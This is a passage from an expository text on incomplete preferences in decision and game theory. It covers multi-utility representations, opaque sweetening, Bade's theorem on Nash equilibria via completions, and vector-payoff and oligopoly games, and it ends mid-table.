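Solution concepts that allow for joint deviations also require such comparisons. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) defines a stricter version, the k-lateral equilibrium, in which no joint change by k players benefits any of them. In its opening example, two friends choose between camping and an amusement park. Each gets 3 if they camp together, 5 if they go to the park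 together and 0 if they split up. Camping together and going to the park together are both Nash equilibria, but only going to the park is a 2-lateral equilibrium, because both friends would gain by switching together from camping to the park.

The game would have the same Nash equilibria if one friend could not compare camping with the park, provided that friend preferred each to going alone. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, discuss a game of the same form. Each player's choices can reveal a preference for matching the other player, but not which of the two equilibria the player prefers, since no player controls both strategies. They conclude that a theorist who calls one equilibrium better for everyone is relying on mental preferences that the players' choices do not reveal.

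The Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma because both suspects would rather both stay quiet than both inform, but neither can bring about that change alone. If they could not compare those two outcomes, both would still inform, because the equilibrium does not depend on that comparison. But we could no longer say that they had made themselves worse off.

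## What replaces the utility function when preferences have gaps?

The coffee drinker in the last section compared coffee with gambles on tea or milk, and every utility for coffee from 0.4 to 0.7 fitted the answers equally well. A theorist can use one of these utilities and accept that it describes only part of the person's preferences, or keep them all. Robert Aumann developed a theory of using one in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed a theory of keeping them all about forty years later.

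### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume totality. His utility function u still gives each outcome a number and each lottery the expected value of those numbers. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y)
- if x ∼ y, then u(x) = u(y)

A higher number always means a preference in an ordinary utility function, but not in Aumann's. If u(x) > u(y), the agent may prefer x or may be unable to compare the two. Equal numbers can likewise mean that the agent is indifferent or that it can't compare them.

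Among the law job with a bonus (A+), the same job without it (A) and the career as a clarinettist (B), the only strict preference is A+ ≻ A, so a utility function can assign any numbers that give A+ more than A. A+, A and B could get 3, 2 and 0, or 1, 0 and 2, or 4, 2 and 2. With total preferences over lotteries, two utility functions for the same agent can differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Here they can differ over whether B comes first, last or level with A.

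More seriously, nobody can recover the preferences from u. Someone who sees only the values 3, 2 and 0 cannot tell whether the agent ranks music last or has no view about it.

The function can still be used to find an option the agent could reasonably choose. An option with the highest u on a menu is always maximal, because any strictly preferred option would have a higher number. But it may not be the only maximal option. With the numbers 4, 2 and 2, a theorist who assumed that the applicant maximises u would predict that they always pick A+ over B and so never join the orchestra, although B is also maximal.

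Aumann (1964) published a correction to the paper under the same title, reporting that Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a corresponding change.

Continuity assumptions can force comparisons. Suppose that mixing any amount of x into y, however little, makes the result better than z. Aumann assumed only that z is then not strictly better than y, which allows y and z to be incomparable. He considered a stronger condition, under which y must be at least as good as z, but thought it too strong for his purposes, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

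### A set of utility functions

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set U of utility functions instead of one. Write E_p(u) for the expected value of u under the lottery p. Their rule is

p ≽ q exactly when no function u in U has E_p(u) < E_q(u).

This is an expected multi-utility representation. It makes precise the vector utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned but did not develop. If one function in the set gives p a higher expected value and another gives q a higher one, the agent has a gap between them. The rule also fits a group that prefers one option to another only when no member objects, and the parent in the first section who deferred to all the children.

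For the three jobs, two functions are enough. The function u₁ leans towards the law and u₂ towards music.

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| u₁ + u₂ | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three comparisons follow from the first two rows:

- A+ against A: 3 > 2 and 1 > 0, so A+ ≻ A.
- A against B: 2 > 0 but 0 < 2, so A ∥ B.
- A+ against B: 3 > 0 but 1 < 2, so A+ ∥ B.

The sum u₁ + u₂ is a one-way utility of Aumann's kind. If the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has at least as high an expected value under both functions and a higher one under at least one of them, so the expected value of the sum is higher too. But the sum gives A and B the same number and A+ a higher one, so it wrongly represents the gap between A and B as indifference and the gap between A+ and B as a preference for A+.

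Other weights don't help. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, then A+ gets 1 + 2w, A gets 2w and B gets 2 − 2w.

| Weight on u₁ | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| exactly 1/4 | A+ ∼ B ≻ A |
| between 1/4 and 1/2 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| exactly 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ∼ B |
| above 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |

Each ranking is a completion of the agent's preferences, meaning a total preorder that keeps every strict preference and indifference and fills the gaps. When there are three outcomes and the agent ranks only A+ above A, these five are the only completions. All five can be built from the set, which doesn't single out any of them.

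The two functions also determine the agent's preferences between lotteries. The lottery L gives A+ with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Its expected values are 2 and 4/3, while those of A, a certain job at the law firm, are 2 and 0. The agent therefore strictly prefers L to A, even though L might lead to the orchestra, which the agent cannot compare with the law firm.

### The theorem and its proof

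The theorem applies when the set of outcomes is a compact metric space. Any finite set qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from $0 to $1 million. Preferences over lotteries must form a preorder and satisfy two axioms.

- Independence: if p ≽ q, then for any lottery r and any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1, λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not upset the comparison.
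- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ at every step of two convergent sequences of lotteries, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if some closed, convex set of continuous utility functions represents them by the rule above. The conditions don't include totality. If we add it, a single utility function is enough, and the result reduces to the usual theorem.

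A 2002 version of the paper, under the pseudonym Manolo, contains a geometric proof. A lottery over the three jobs is a list of three probabilities, and the difference p − q lists the changes in probability from q to p. For example, getting A+ for certain instead of A is the change (1, −1, 0). Independence implies that only the direction of the change matters, so if the agent welcomes a change from one starting point, it welcomes that change from any other. The welcome directions form a convex cone C, since two welcome changes add up to another. Continuity implies that C includes its boundary.

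Now suppose that p ≽ q is false. Then p − q lies outside C, and by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a flat surface through the origin with C on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This surface corresponds to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Multiplying each outcome's change in probability by its number and adding up the results gives the change in expected utility. Under this function, no welcome change lowers expected utility, but p has a lower expected utility than q. Let U be the set of all utility functions under which no welcome change lowers expected utility. Then p ≽ q holds exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in U.

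In the example, all the changes lie in a plane and C is a wedge. Its edges are the change from A to L, to which u₁ assigns zero, and the change from an even chance of A or B to A+, to which u₂ assigns zero. Filling in the gaps widens the wedge to a half-plane, which has only one straight boundary, so a single function describes it.

The set U is not unique. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once constants are added. So we may multiply a function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or put sums of existing functions into the set. Replacing u₁ by 10u₁, for example, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but changes the sum, which now gives A+, A and B the values 31, 20 and 2 and puts the law well ahead of music. A and B tied in the original sum only because of the choice of units.

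Adding a function formed by subtraction can change the agent's preferences. For example, 2u₁ − u₂ gives the three jobs values of 5, 4 and −2, and adding it to the set leaves all three comparisons between jobs unchanged. But it gives L only 8/3, against 4 for A, so the agent would no longer prefer L to A. The sets {u₁, u₂} and {u₁, u₂, 2u₁ − u₂} therefore represent different preferences, but only comparisons involving lotteries reveal the difference.

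Manolo also uses the theorem to construct a one-way utility for any compact set of outcomes, even an infinite one. The construction adds up a sequence of functions from U, with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. Aumann had been pessimistic about infinite sets, but his counterexample did not concern lotteries.

McCarthy and colleagues show that independence and a weaker continuity axiom are enough for a set of expected utility functions to represent the preferences when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does in any finite game. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both axioms but have no such representation.

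### Choosing with several functions

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) shows that maximising each function in U in turn to find everything the agent could choose can also select lotteries that are not maximal. This can happen because some functions in U may give equal values to two lotteries when the agent strictly prefers one of them. In the example, u₁ gives both L and A the value 2, so someone who maximised u₁ alone could choose A when L was available, although A is not maximal.

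Evren's remedy is a different representation, in which an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives it a strictly higher value. This needs a different continuity axiom, which changes the agent's preferences at the edge of a gap. If the utility of coffee runs from 0.4 to 0.7, Dubra and colleagues' rule makes the gamble strictly better than coffee when the chance of tea is exactly 0.7. On Evren's rule, the agent still has a gap at that point. If the agent can also choose any mixture of the available lotteries, maximising the functions in Evren's representation one at a time finds all the maximal lotteries and no others.

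The proviso about mixtures is needed because, without them, an option can be maximal even if no weighting of the two functions puts it first. Suppose the applicant could also teach music theory, a job T worth 0.8 on both functions. T is incomparable to A (2 and 0) and to B (0 and 2), so it is maximal on a menu of the three. But under any weighting, A or B has a weighted value of at least 1, while T has only 0.8. If the applicant may toss a coin between A and B, the toss is worth 1 on both functions, so it is strictly better than T and T is no longer maximal.

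In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) finds this kind of preference hard to accept. The applicant prefers the coin toss to T, but the toss can only lead to A or B, and the applicant prefers neither of these to T. Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. When preferences are total, every reasonable theory satisfies this axiom. When preferences have gaps and the set of outcomes is rich enough, the axiom conflicts with independence, and so with every expected multi-utility representation. Lederman gives up independence and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker independence axiom is consistent.

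In his own example, a consumer has no preference between keeping their present holdings and either trading two oranges for four apples or trading two apples for four oranges. An even chance of the two trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would like. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the appeal to averages with a choice of pay packages. One offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. They think that someone for whom each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and likewise each extra day, would sensibly prefer the first package, even without preferring it to either possible outcome of the gamble.

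Averages are most persuasive when the choice is repeated. A consumer who accepts the fruit lottery a hundred times gains, on average, a hundred apples and a hundred oranges. In a single play the consumer ends up short of one fruit or the other, so Lederman's objection is stronger.

### Sets of beliefs

So far the agent has known the probabilities but been unsure how to value the outcomes. The economist Truman Bewley studied the reverse case. His agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions over the states of the world, and finds option A at least as good as option B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every distribution in the set.

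Suppose an agent thinks that the probability of rain is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet pays 1 if it rains and −1 if it does not, and refusing it pays 0, all in units of utility. The expected utility of the bet runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the agent cannot compare betting with refusing. Raising the prize to 1.1 does not change this, because the bet's expected utility is still −0.16 if the probability of rain is 0.4. With a prize of 2, the expected utility is at least 0.2 across the whole range of probabilities, and the agent prefers to bet.

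Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, points out that the mathematics is the same with the roles of probability and utility exchanged. Combining the two kinds of gap is harder. An agent may have a set of pairs, each with its own beliefs and utilities, but an average of two such pairs is usually not a pair of the same kind. The set is then not convex, so the separation argument no longer applies directly.

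In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) generalise Bewley's model by giving the agent several sets of beliefs. They picture the agent as a group of selves, each of which follows Bewley's rule with its own set. The agent finds one option at least as good as another if any self does. With a single self, this is Bewley's model. If each self has one probability distribution, it becomes the "justifiable" model of Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, in which one supporting belief is enough.

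Justifiable preferences are total but not always transitive. In the rain example, some beliefs support betting and others support refusing, so the agent counts as indifferent between the two, even when the prize rises to 1.1. Yet the agent strictly prefers the bet with the larger prize to the original bet. This is the same pattern as A, A+ and B, but with intransitivity instead of a gap. Nakamura and Yanagita's general model allows preferences that are neither total nor transitive. They restore totality by accepting a comparison if some self supports it on all of its beliefs or every self supports it on at least one. Requiring both conditions instead restores a weak form of transitivity.

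### Two boxes and a bonus

A puzzle in *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) shows how much depends on treating a lottery as only prizes with probabilities. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the law contract and which gets the orchestra contract. A bonus then goes into the right-hand box, in full view. By assumption, the agent also cannot compare A with B+, the orchestra job with the bonus.

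| | Law contract in right box | Orchestra contract in right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take left box | B | A |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. On any utility function u, the right box exceeds the left in expected value by

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Adding the bonus to either job raises its utility on at least one function in the set and lowers it on none, so the agent strictly prefers the right box. For instance, if B+ is worth 1 on u₁ and 3 on u₂, the right box is worth 2 on both functions and the left box is worth 1. Yet the two prizes in each column of the table are incomparable.

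Hare gives two arguments for taking the right box. The first is that the agent knows of a reason to take it, the bonus, and of no reason to take the left one instead. The second compares the case with one in which a single closed box holds one of the two contracts, and the agent may take the box with or without the bonus. Refusing the bonus there would be irrational. Both cases offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so if only those matter, taking the left box is irrational too. Hare leans towards prospectism, the theory that an option is permissible exactly when it maximises expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. Prospectism permits only the right box, because it has the higher expected utility on every completion.

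He also sees a case for allowing the left box. If the agent could look inside both boxes, they would have no preference between the contents, whichever way the coin had landed. It seems permissible to adopt the attitude one knows one would have with full information.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) side with this second line of thought. Under their principle, Competitiveness, an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. The left box meets this condition. They deny that the single box is a fair comparison, because there taking the bonus gets the agent something they prefer however the coin landed, which never happens with two boxes.

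Bales and colleagues object to the argument from reasons with an example. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and it puts a dollar in the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to both. The recipient wants casual clothes and a suit together far more than anything else, and only the left box can provide them. Yet both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so someone who counted these features separately would take the right box for the dollar. This is a good objection to counting features, but it does not apply to expected multi-utility, whose functions assign values to whole outcomes and can rank the left box higher.

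Competitiveness also has a stronger version, which requires the agent to take a competitive option if there is one. Francis and Gustafsson give an example that counts against principles of this kind. In three equally likely states, one gamble yields A+, B, A; another yields A, A+, B; and a third yields B, A, A+. In a choice between the first two, only the first is competitive, because it is better in one state and incomparable in the others. The agent must therefore choose the first over the second and, for the same reason, the second over the third and the third over the first. These required choices form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Bales and colleagues rely on the weaker principle, which avoids the cycle.

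Francis and Gustafsson also reject the weaker principle. They first dispute the appeal to full information. Suppose one gamble yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields the reverse. An agent who knew how the coin landed would not be indifferent between the gambles, whichever way it fell, but an agent who has not seen the coin should be. So knowing that we would have an attitude later does not always justify adopting it now.

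Their positive argument adds a third option, in which the contracts swap boxes and there is no bonus. The right box is better than this option in every state. The left box differs from this option only in which job comes with heads and which with tails. If the agent is indifferent between this option and the left box, then by transitivity the right box is better than the left.

The argument that the agent should be indifferent starts with options the agent can rank. Let C be unemployment, which is worse than either job in every respect. The agent should not care whether heads brings the law job and tails unemployment, or the other way round, and the same goes for the orchestra job. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

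| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each step down the table swaps unemployment with one of the jobs and leaves the remaining state unchanged. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent ignores states where two gambles have the same outcome, so it is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, G₁ and G₄ are then equally good. G₄ is just G₁ with the jobs in states 1 and 2 swapped, so the agent should not care which state brings which job.

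Anyone who permits choosing the left box has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the comparison with unemployment. Each is a lot to give up for a principle whose main attraction is that it looks obvious one state at a time. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, also argues for comparing lotteries by their chances of better outcomes when some outcomes are incomparable. Lederman's theory is compatible with preferring the right box, since Negative Dominance allows that preference when one of the box's prizes, A+, is better than A. So someone can defend the bonus without accepting every consequence of expected multi-utility.

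### When an opponent randomizes

The table of boxes is also a payoff table if another player, instead of the coin, decides where the contracts go. The applicant then has two strategies, taking the left box or taking the right. Both are maximal replies to either placement, because the prizes in each column are incomparable.

If the other player randomizes, the answer depends on the theory. Let r be the probability that the law contract is in the right box. On u₁, the right box is worth 1 + 2r and the left 2 − 2r, so the right box is at least as good when r is 1/4 or more. On u₂, the right box is worth 3 − 2r and the left 2r, so the right box is at least as good when r is 3/4 or less. Under expected multi-utility, the right box is therefore the only maximal reply when r is between 1/4 and 3/4 inclusive. Outside that range, the boxes are incomparable. When r is 1/6, the right box most likely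 holds the orchestra contract and the left the law contract, and the small bonus in the right box is not enough to make it the better choice.

Under Competitiveness, the left box is permissible for every value of r. Suppose the other player does not care what happens and places the contracts by tossing a fair coin. The applicant can then take the left box in equilibrium if players may choose any competitive strategy, but not if they must choose a maximal lottery under expected multi-utility.

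When preferences have gaps, a strategy can be no worse than another against each of the opponent's actions and still be worse against a mixture of those actions. This cannot happen to a player with total preferences who maximises expected utility.

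## What happens to Nash equilibrium without totality?

The applicant who cannot compare the law firm with the orchestra plays a game with three equilibria. A theorist could instead fill the gaps in the applicant's preferences and solve the ordinary game that results. Bade proved in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) that doing this for every way of filling the gaps gives, in total, the same equilibria as leaving the gaps in place.

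### Bade's theorem

A completion of a game G has the same players and strategies as G, but replaces each player's preferences with one of their completions. Let E(G) be the set of equilibria of G. The theorem is that

E(G) = the union of E(G′) over all completions G′ of G.

A profile is therefore an equilibrium of the game with gaps exactly when it is an equilibrium of at least one completion.

In the job game, the firm's preferences are already total and the applicant's have five completions.

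| Applicant's completed ranking | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | orchestra with bonus offered; orchestra without |
| A+ ∼ B ≻ A | orchestra with bonus offered; orchestra without |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | orchestra without |
| A+ ≻ A ∼ B | orchestra without; law firm without |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | law firm without |

The rows together contain the three equilibria of the original game and no others, but no single row contains all three. An applicant with total preferences will turn down the bonus for the orchestra only if they find B at least as good as A+, and will join the firm without a bonus only if they find A at least as good as B. To be willing to do both, they would have to find A at least as good as A+.

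One half of the proof shows that every equilibrium of a completion is also an equilibrium of G. Suppose that s* is an equilibrium of a completion but not of G. Then some player in G strictly prefers a deviation from s*. A completion keeps every strict preference, so the player also strictly prefers that deviation in the completion, which contradicts the assumption that s* is an equilibrium there.

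For the other half, suppose that s* is an equilibrium of G. Let D be the set of profiles that player i can reach from s* by changing only their own strategy. Player i does not strictly prefer any profile in D to s*. We need a completion of i's preferences that ranks s* at least as high as every profile in D.

1. Add the comparison s* ≽ d for every d in D, along with everything that then follows by transitivity. In the new relation, x is at least as good as y if x ≽ y held already, or if x ≽ s* and d ≽ y for some d in D.
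2. Check that this reverses no strict preference. If y ≻ x originally and the new relation also puts x at least as high as y, then d ≽ y ≻ x ≽ s* for some d in D. Player i would then strictly prefer d to s*, which is impossible.
3. Fill the remaining gaps one at a time. If y and z are still incomparable, add y ≽ z and its consequences. The check in step 2 works again, with y in place of s* and z in place of d.

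If there are finitely many profiles, this process ends with a total preorder in which s* is a greatest option in D. Doing the same for every player gives a completion of the game in which s* is an equilibrium.

With infinitely many profiles, the process may never end. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order, even on an infinite set, extends to a total one, and others later proved the same for preorders. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, uses a result of this kind to prove a version of Bade's theorem for preferences that need not be transitive. This version assumes that there are no ties and that no chain of comparisons leads back to where it started.

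*Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences* (Gerasimou, 2018) follows Bade in explaining two ways to read the theorem. The players may be unable to compare some outcomes. Or they may have total preferences that are known to them but not to the theorist, in which case the union contains every profile that the theorist cannot rule out. On the second reading, a prediction is safe only if it holds in every completion. No equilibrium of the job game meets this condition, since the first and last rows of the table have no equilibrium in common.

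### Fewer preferences, more equilibria

Removing strict preferences from a game never removes an equilibrium, because it cannot give any player a strictly preferred deviation that they didn't have before. Le Roux proves this for sequential games and shows that only preferences over outcomes that occur in the game matter.

The result covers replacing a strict preference or an indifference with incomparability, but not deleting only one direction of an indifference. If x ∼ y, deleting x ≽ y while keeping y ≽ x creates the strict preference y ≻ x, which could destroy an equilibrium at x.

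Gaps in preferences therefore never remove a game's equilibria, but they can leave it with too many. If no player has any strict preferences, every profile is an equilibrium. A review of Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* notes that a good way of selecting among the many equilibria is desirable, but that the paper suggests the usual refinements are less promising than one would hope. Kokkala and colleagues doubt that a player has a clear incentive to stay at an equilibrium when another reply is incomparable to the current one.

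Removing a comparison from a player's preferences can stop a strategy from being dominant, but it can't stop a strategy profile from being a Nash equilibrium. A dominant strategy must be at least as good as each alternative whatever the other players do, while an equilibrium only requires that no player strictly prefer the outcome of changing their own strategy alone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, informing is dominant. Now suppose that, perhaps out of loyalty, neither suspect can compare being the only informer with both staying quiet, and that their other preferences are unchanged. Informing is no longer a greatest reply to a partner who stays quiet, so it is not dominant. Both suspects informing is still an equilibrium, but both staying quiet is now one too.

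Gerasimou studies a weaker notion of dominance that still applies in this example. One strategy partially dominates another if it is never strictly worse, whatever the others do, and is strictly better in at least one case. Informing partially dominates staying quiet because it is better when the other player informs and the two are incomparable when the other player stays quiet. If every player has a strategy that partially dominates all their others, these strategies form an equilibrium, though there may be other equilibria.

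Repeatedly eliminating partially dominated strategies is less reliable. In one of Gerasimou's examples, strategy D is eliminated because M partially dominates it, and M is later eliminated because U partially dominates it. The profile that remains is not an equilibrium, because the player would rather switch from U back to D. This problem does not arise with weak dominance, which requires a strategy to be at least as good in every case and better in at least one. If weakly dominated strategies are eliminated until no player strictly prefers any remaining strategy to another, every remaining profile is an equilibrium of the original game. This can select one equilibrium from several, but many games have no weakly dominated strategies to eliminate.

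### A game with vector payoffs

A vector payoff has several components, such as profit and sales, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. A player strictly prefers one vector payoff to another if the first is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. In the following game, Row's payoff has two components and Column's is a single number, written after the semicolon.

| | L | R |
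|---|---|---|
| T | (3, 0); 1 | (1, 1); 0 |
| B | (0, 2); 0 | (2, 2); 1 |

Column prefers L against T and R against B, so only TL and BR can be pure equilibria. Both are, because Row does not prefer to deviate from either. Moving from BR to TR would give Row (1, 1) instead of (2, 2), which is worse. Moving from TL to BL would give Row (0, 2) instead of (3, 0), and Row cannot compare these.

To find these equilibria through completions, we can replace Row's payoff with a weighted sum of its two components, giving the first a weight w and the second 1 − w, where w is strictly between 0 and 1. Theorists call this scalarization. Against L, T is worth 3w and B is worth 2 − 2w. Against R, T is worth 1 and B is worth 2. TL is therefore an equilibrium only if 3w ≥ 2 − 2w, so w must be at least 0.4. BR is an equilibrium for every weight.

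Now suppose that the players can randomise. Let p be the probability that Row plays T and q the probability that Column plays L. Column's expected payoff is p from L and 1 − p from R, so Column is willing to randomise only if p = 1/2. Row's expected payoffs are

- (1 + 2q, 1 − q) from T
- (2 − 2q, 2) from B.

B is always better on the second component, and T is better on the first only when q is above 1/4. Row therefore strictly prefers B when q is 1/4 or less. When q is above 1/4, T and B are incomparable, as are any two different mixtures of them, so every value of p is a maximal reply.

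Apart from BR, the game has two continuous families of equilibria:

- Row plays T with probability 1/2, and Column plays L with any probability above 1/4.
- Column plays L for certain, and Row plays T with any probability from 1/2 to 1.

If Row had total preferences, Row would randomise only if Column's probability q made T and B equal in value. With weight w on the first component, this happens at q = 1/(5w − 1). As w rises from 0.4 towards 1, q falls from 1 towards 1/4, which gives the first family. The second comes from w = 0.4, where T and B tie against L.

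The value q = 1/4 itself would need w = 1, which ignores the second component. The resulting ranking is not a completion of Row's preferences, because it treats T, worth (1.5, 0.75), as equal to B, worth (1.5, 2).

The gap in Row's preferences makes many of these outcomes possible, but both players would prefer BR to any outcome in the first family. At BR, Column gets 1 instead of 1/2, and Row gets 2 on both components instead of 1.5 on the first and less than 1.4 on the second. Neither player can reach BR by changing only their own strategy.

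Taking weighted sums of each player's payoff components yields every mixed equilibrium of this game. Lloyd Shapley proved a similar result for finite zero-sum games in 1959. Bade extended the method to games in which each component of a player's payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. Concavity means that the payoff from an average of two strategies is at least as high as the average of their payoffs. The payoffs a player can reach, together with all lower ones, then form a convex set, and every maximal payoff lies on its edge. A straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two components) touches the set at each maximal payoff, and its slope gives the weights.

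### When mixing destroys a pure equilibrium

If payoffs are single numbers, a pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players may randomise, because a mixture of strategies never does better than the best strategy in it. With vector payoffs, a mixture can do better than a player's equilibrium strategy even when no single strategy in the mixture does, so a pure equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium once players can randomise.

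Suppose that a player's three strategies are worth (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), whatever the others do. None is better than another, so the player could choose any of them in a pure equilibrium. But an even mixture of the first two is worth (1, 1), which is better than (0.9, 0.9). As with the job teaching music theory, no weighted sum ranks the third strategy first.

This is compatible with the result about removing preferences, which assumes that the players' strategies stay the same. Randomising adds new strategies, and one of them may be an improvement. It is also compatible with Bade's theorem, because completions do not have to be weighted sums. For example, ranking payoffs by their lower component, and breaking ties by their sum, keeps all the player's strict preferences and puts (0.9, 0.9) above (2, 0) and (0, 2).

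Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues show that, in finite games with vector payoffs, the pure equilibria that disappear when players can mix are exactly those that are not equilibria under any weighted sum of the payoffs. In their example, a player can get (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3). The first is part of a pure equilibrium, but an even mixture of the other two gives (4.5, 4.5), which is better in both components.

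Evren treats the disappearance as a refinement of Nash equilibrium that keeps a pure strategy only if no mixture is better. The refinement is reasonable if the player can randomise and cares about averages. Someone who shares Lederman's objection to averages would reject it, because the player prefers neither (2, 0) nor (0, 2) to (0.9, 0.9).

The refinement is harder to defend if a mixed strategy only describes what the other players expect, because the player then has no coin to flip instead of choosing (0.9, 0.9). A theorist who adds mixed strategies just to guarantee that an equilibrium exists may therefore discard equilibria that the players had no reason to leave.

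### Completions that depend on a reference point

Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues recover the missing equilibria by replacing the weighted sum with a function that depends on the profile they are testing. Suppose the player's payoff at that profile is (a, b). In its simplest form, the function gives any payoff (x, y) the value

φ(x, y) = min(x − a, y − b).

The reference payoff (a, b) has value 0. A payoff that is lower in either component has a negative value, however much higher it is in the other. With (0.9, 0.9) as the reference, both (2, 0) and (0, 2) have value −0.9, so the third strategy is best.

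The function φ is a special case of one that Christiane Gerstewitz introduced in optimisation theory. Under φ, no gain in one component can make up for a loss in the other, whereas a weighted sum trades one for the other at the same rate everywhere.

A payoff that is higher in one component and equal in the other also has value 0, although the player strictly prefers it to the reference. The method therefore works best for strict equilibria, in which no player has another strategy at least as good as the one they are using. Every strict equilibrium of the original game is a strict equilibrium under φ for some choice of reference points, and any strict equilibrium under φ is also one in the original game, so a theorist can search over reference points without knowing the equilibria in advance.

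A player in a strict equilibrium would be worse off after any deviation if preferences are total. Without totality, the player may have several alternatives that are incomparable to the current strategy. Switching to one of these would not make the player worse off, so the equilibrium is less secure.

In Bade's theorem, a completion has to respect all of a player's preferences. In the method of Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, the function only has to be right about deviations from the profile being tested, and they prove that their conditions on these comparisons are as weak as possible. A function with three values is enough: 1 for a deviation the player strictly prefers, 0 for one that is equally good and −1 for anything else.

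This generality makes a reference point less informative than a weight on profit, which describes something about a firm that might also predict its behaviour in other markets. A reference point chosen to match an equilibrium shows that the profile is stable, but does not explain how the players reached it. It explains more if there is independent evidence for it, such as a published target or a plan already in force.

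### Firms that want both profit and revenue

Bade applies the theorem to oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, and assumes that each firm wants both high profits and high sales. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, each unit costs 3 to make, and each firm cares about both profit and revenue but has no set rate at which it would trade one for the other.

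If the other firm produces q, a firm's profit is highest at an output of (9 − q)/2 and its revenue is highest at (12 − q)/2. Between these two outputs, producing more raises revenue but lowers profit, so every quantity in this range is a maximal reply. No quantity outside the range is, because the firm could raise both profit and revenue by moving toward it.

Profit and revenue are both concave in the firm's own output, so we can find all the equilibria by having each firm maximize a weighted sum of the two. If the firms put weights w₁ and w₂ on profit and the rest on revenue, they produce 4 − 2w₁ + w₂ and 4 − 2w₂ + w₁, and the price is 4 + w₁ + w₂.

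| Weights on profit | Outputs | Price | Profits | Revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 and 9 | 18 and 18 |
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 0 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 5 | 10 and 4 | 25 and 10 |

Each pair of weights gives one equilibrium when preferences are total. If preferences have gaps, all of these outcomes are equilibria of the same game, and the price can be anything from 4 to 6.

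Two firms that both pursue revenue earn less revenue and less profit than two that both pursue profit. But a firm that pursues revenue against a profit-maximising rival earns a profit of 10 instead of 9, because the rival cuts its output. In the 1980s, John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas used weighted sums of this kind to study how owners might gain by giving managers goals other than profit.

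Weighted sums are not enough in the duopoly that Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues construct. Firm 1 can produce 4, 6 or 7 units at a cost of 1 each, and firm 2 can produce 1, 2 or 3 units at a cost of 1.82 each. Producing 6 units gives firm 1 more profit and more revenue than its other options, whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 then faces these choices:

| Firm 2's output | Price | Profit | Revenue | φ, with 2 units as reference |
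|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.18 | 6 | −0.4 |
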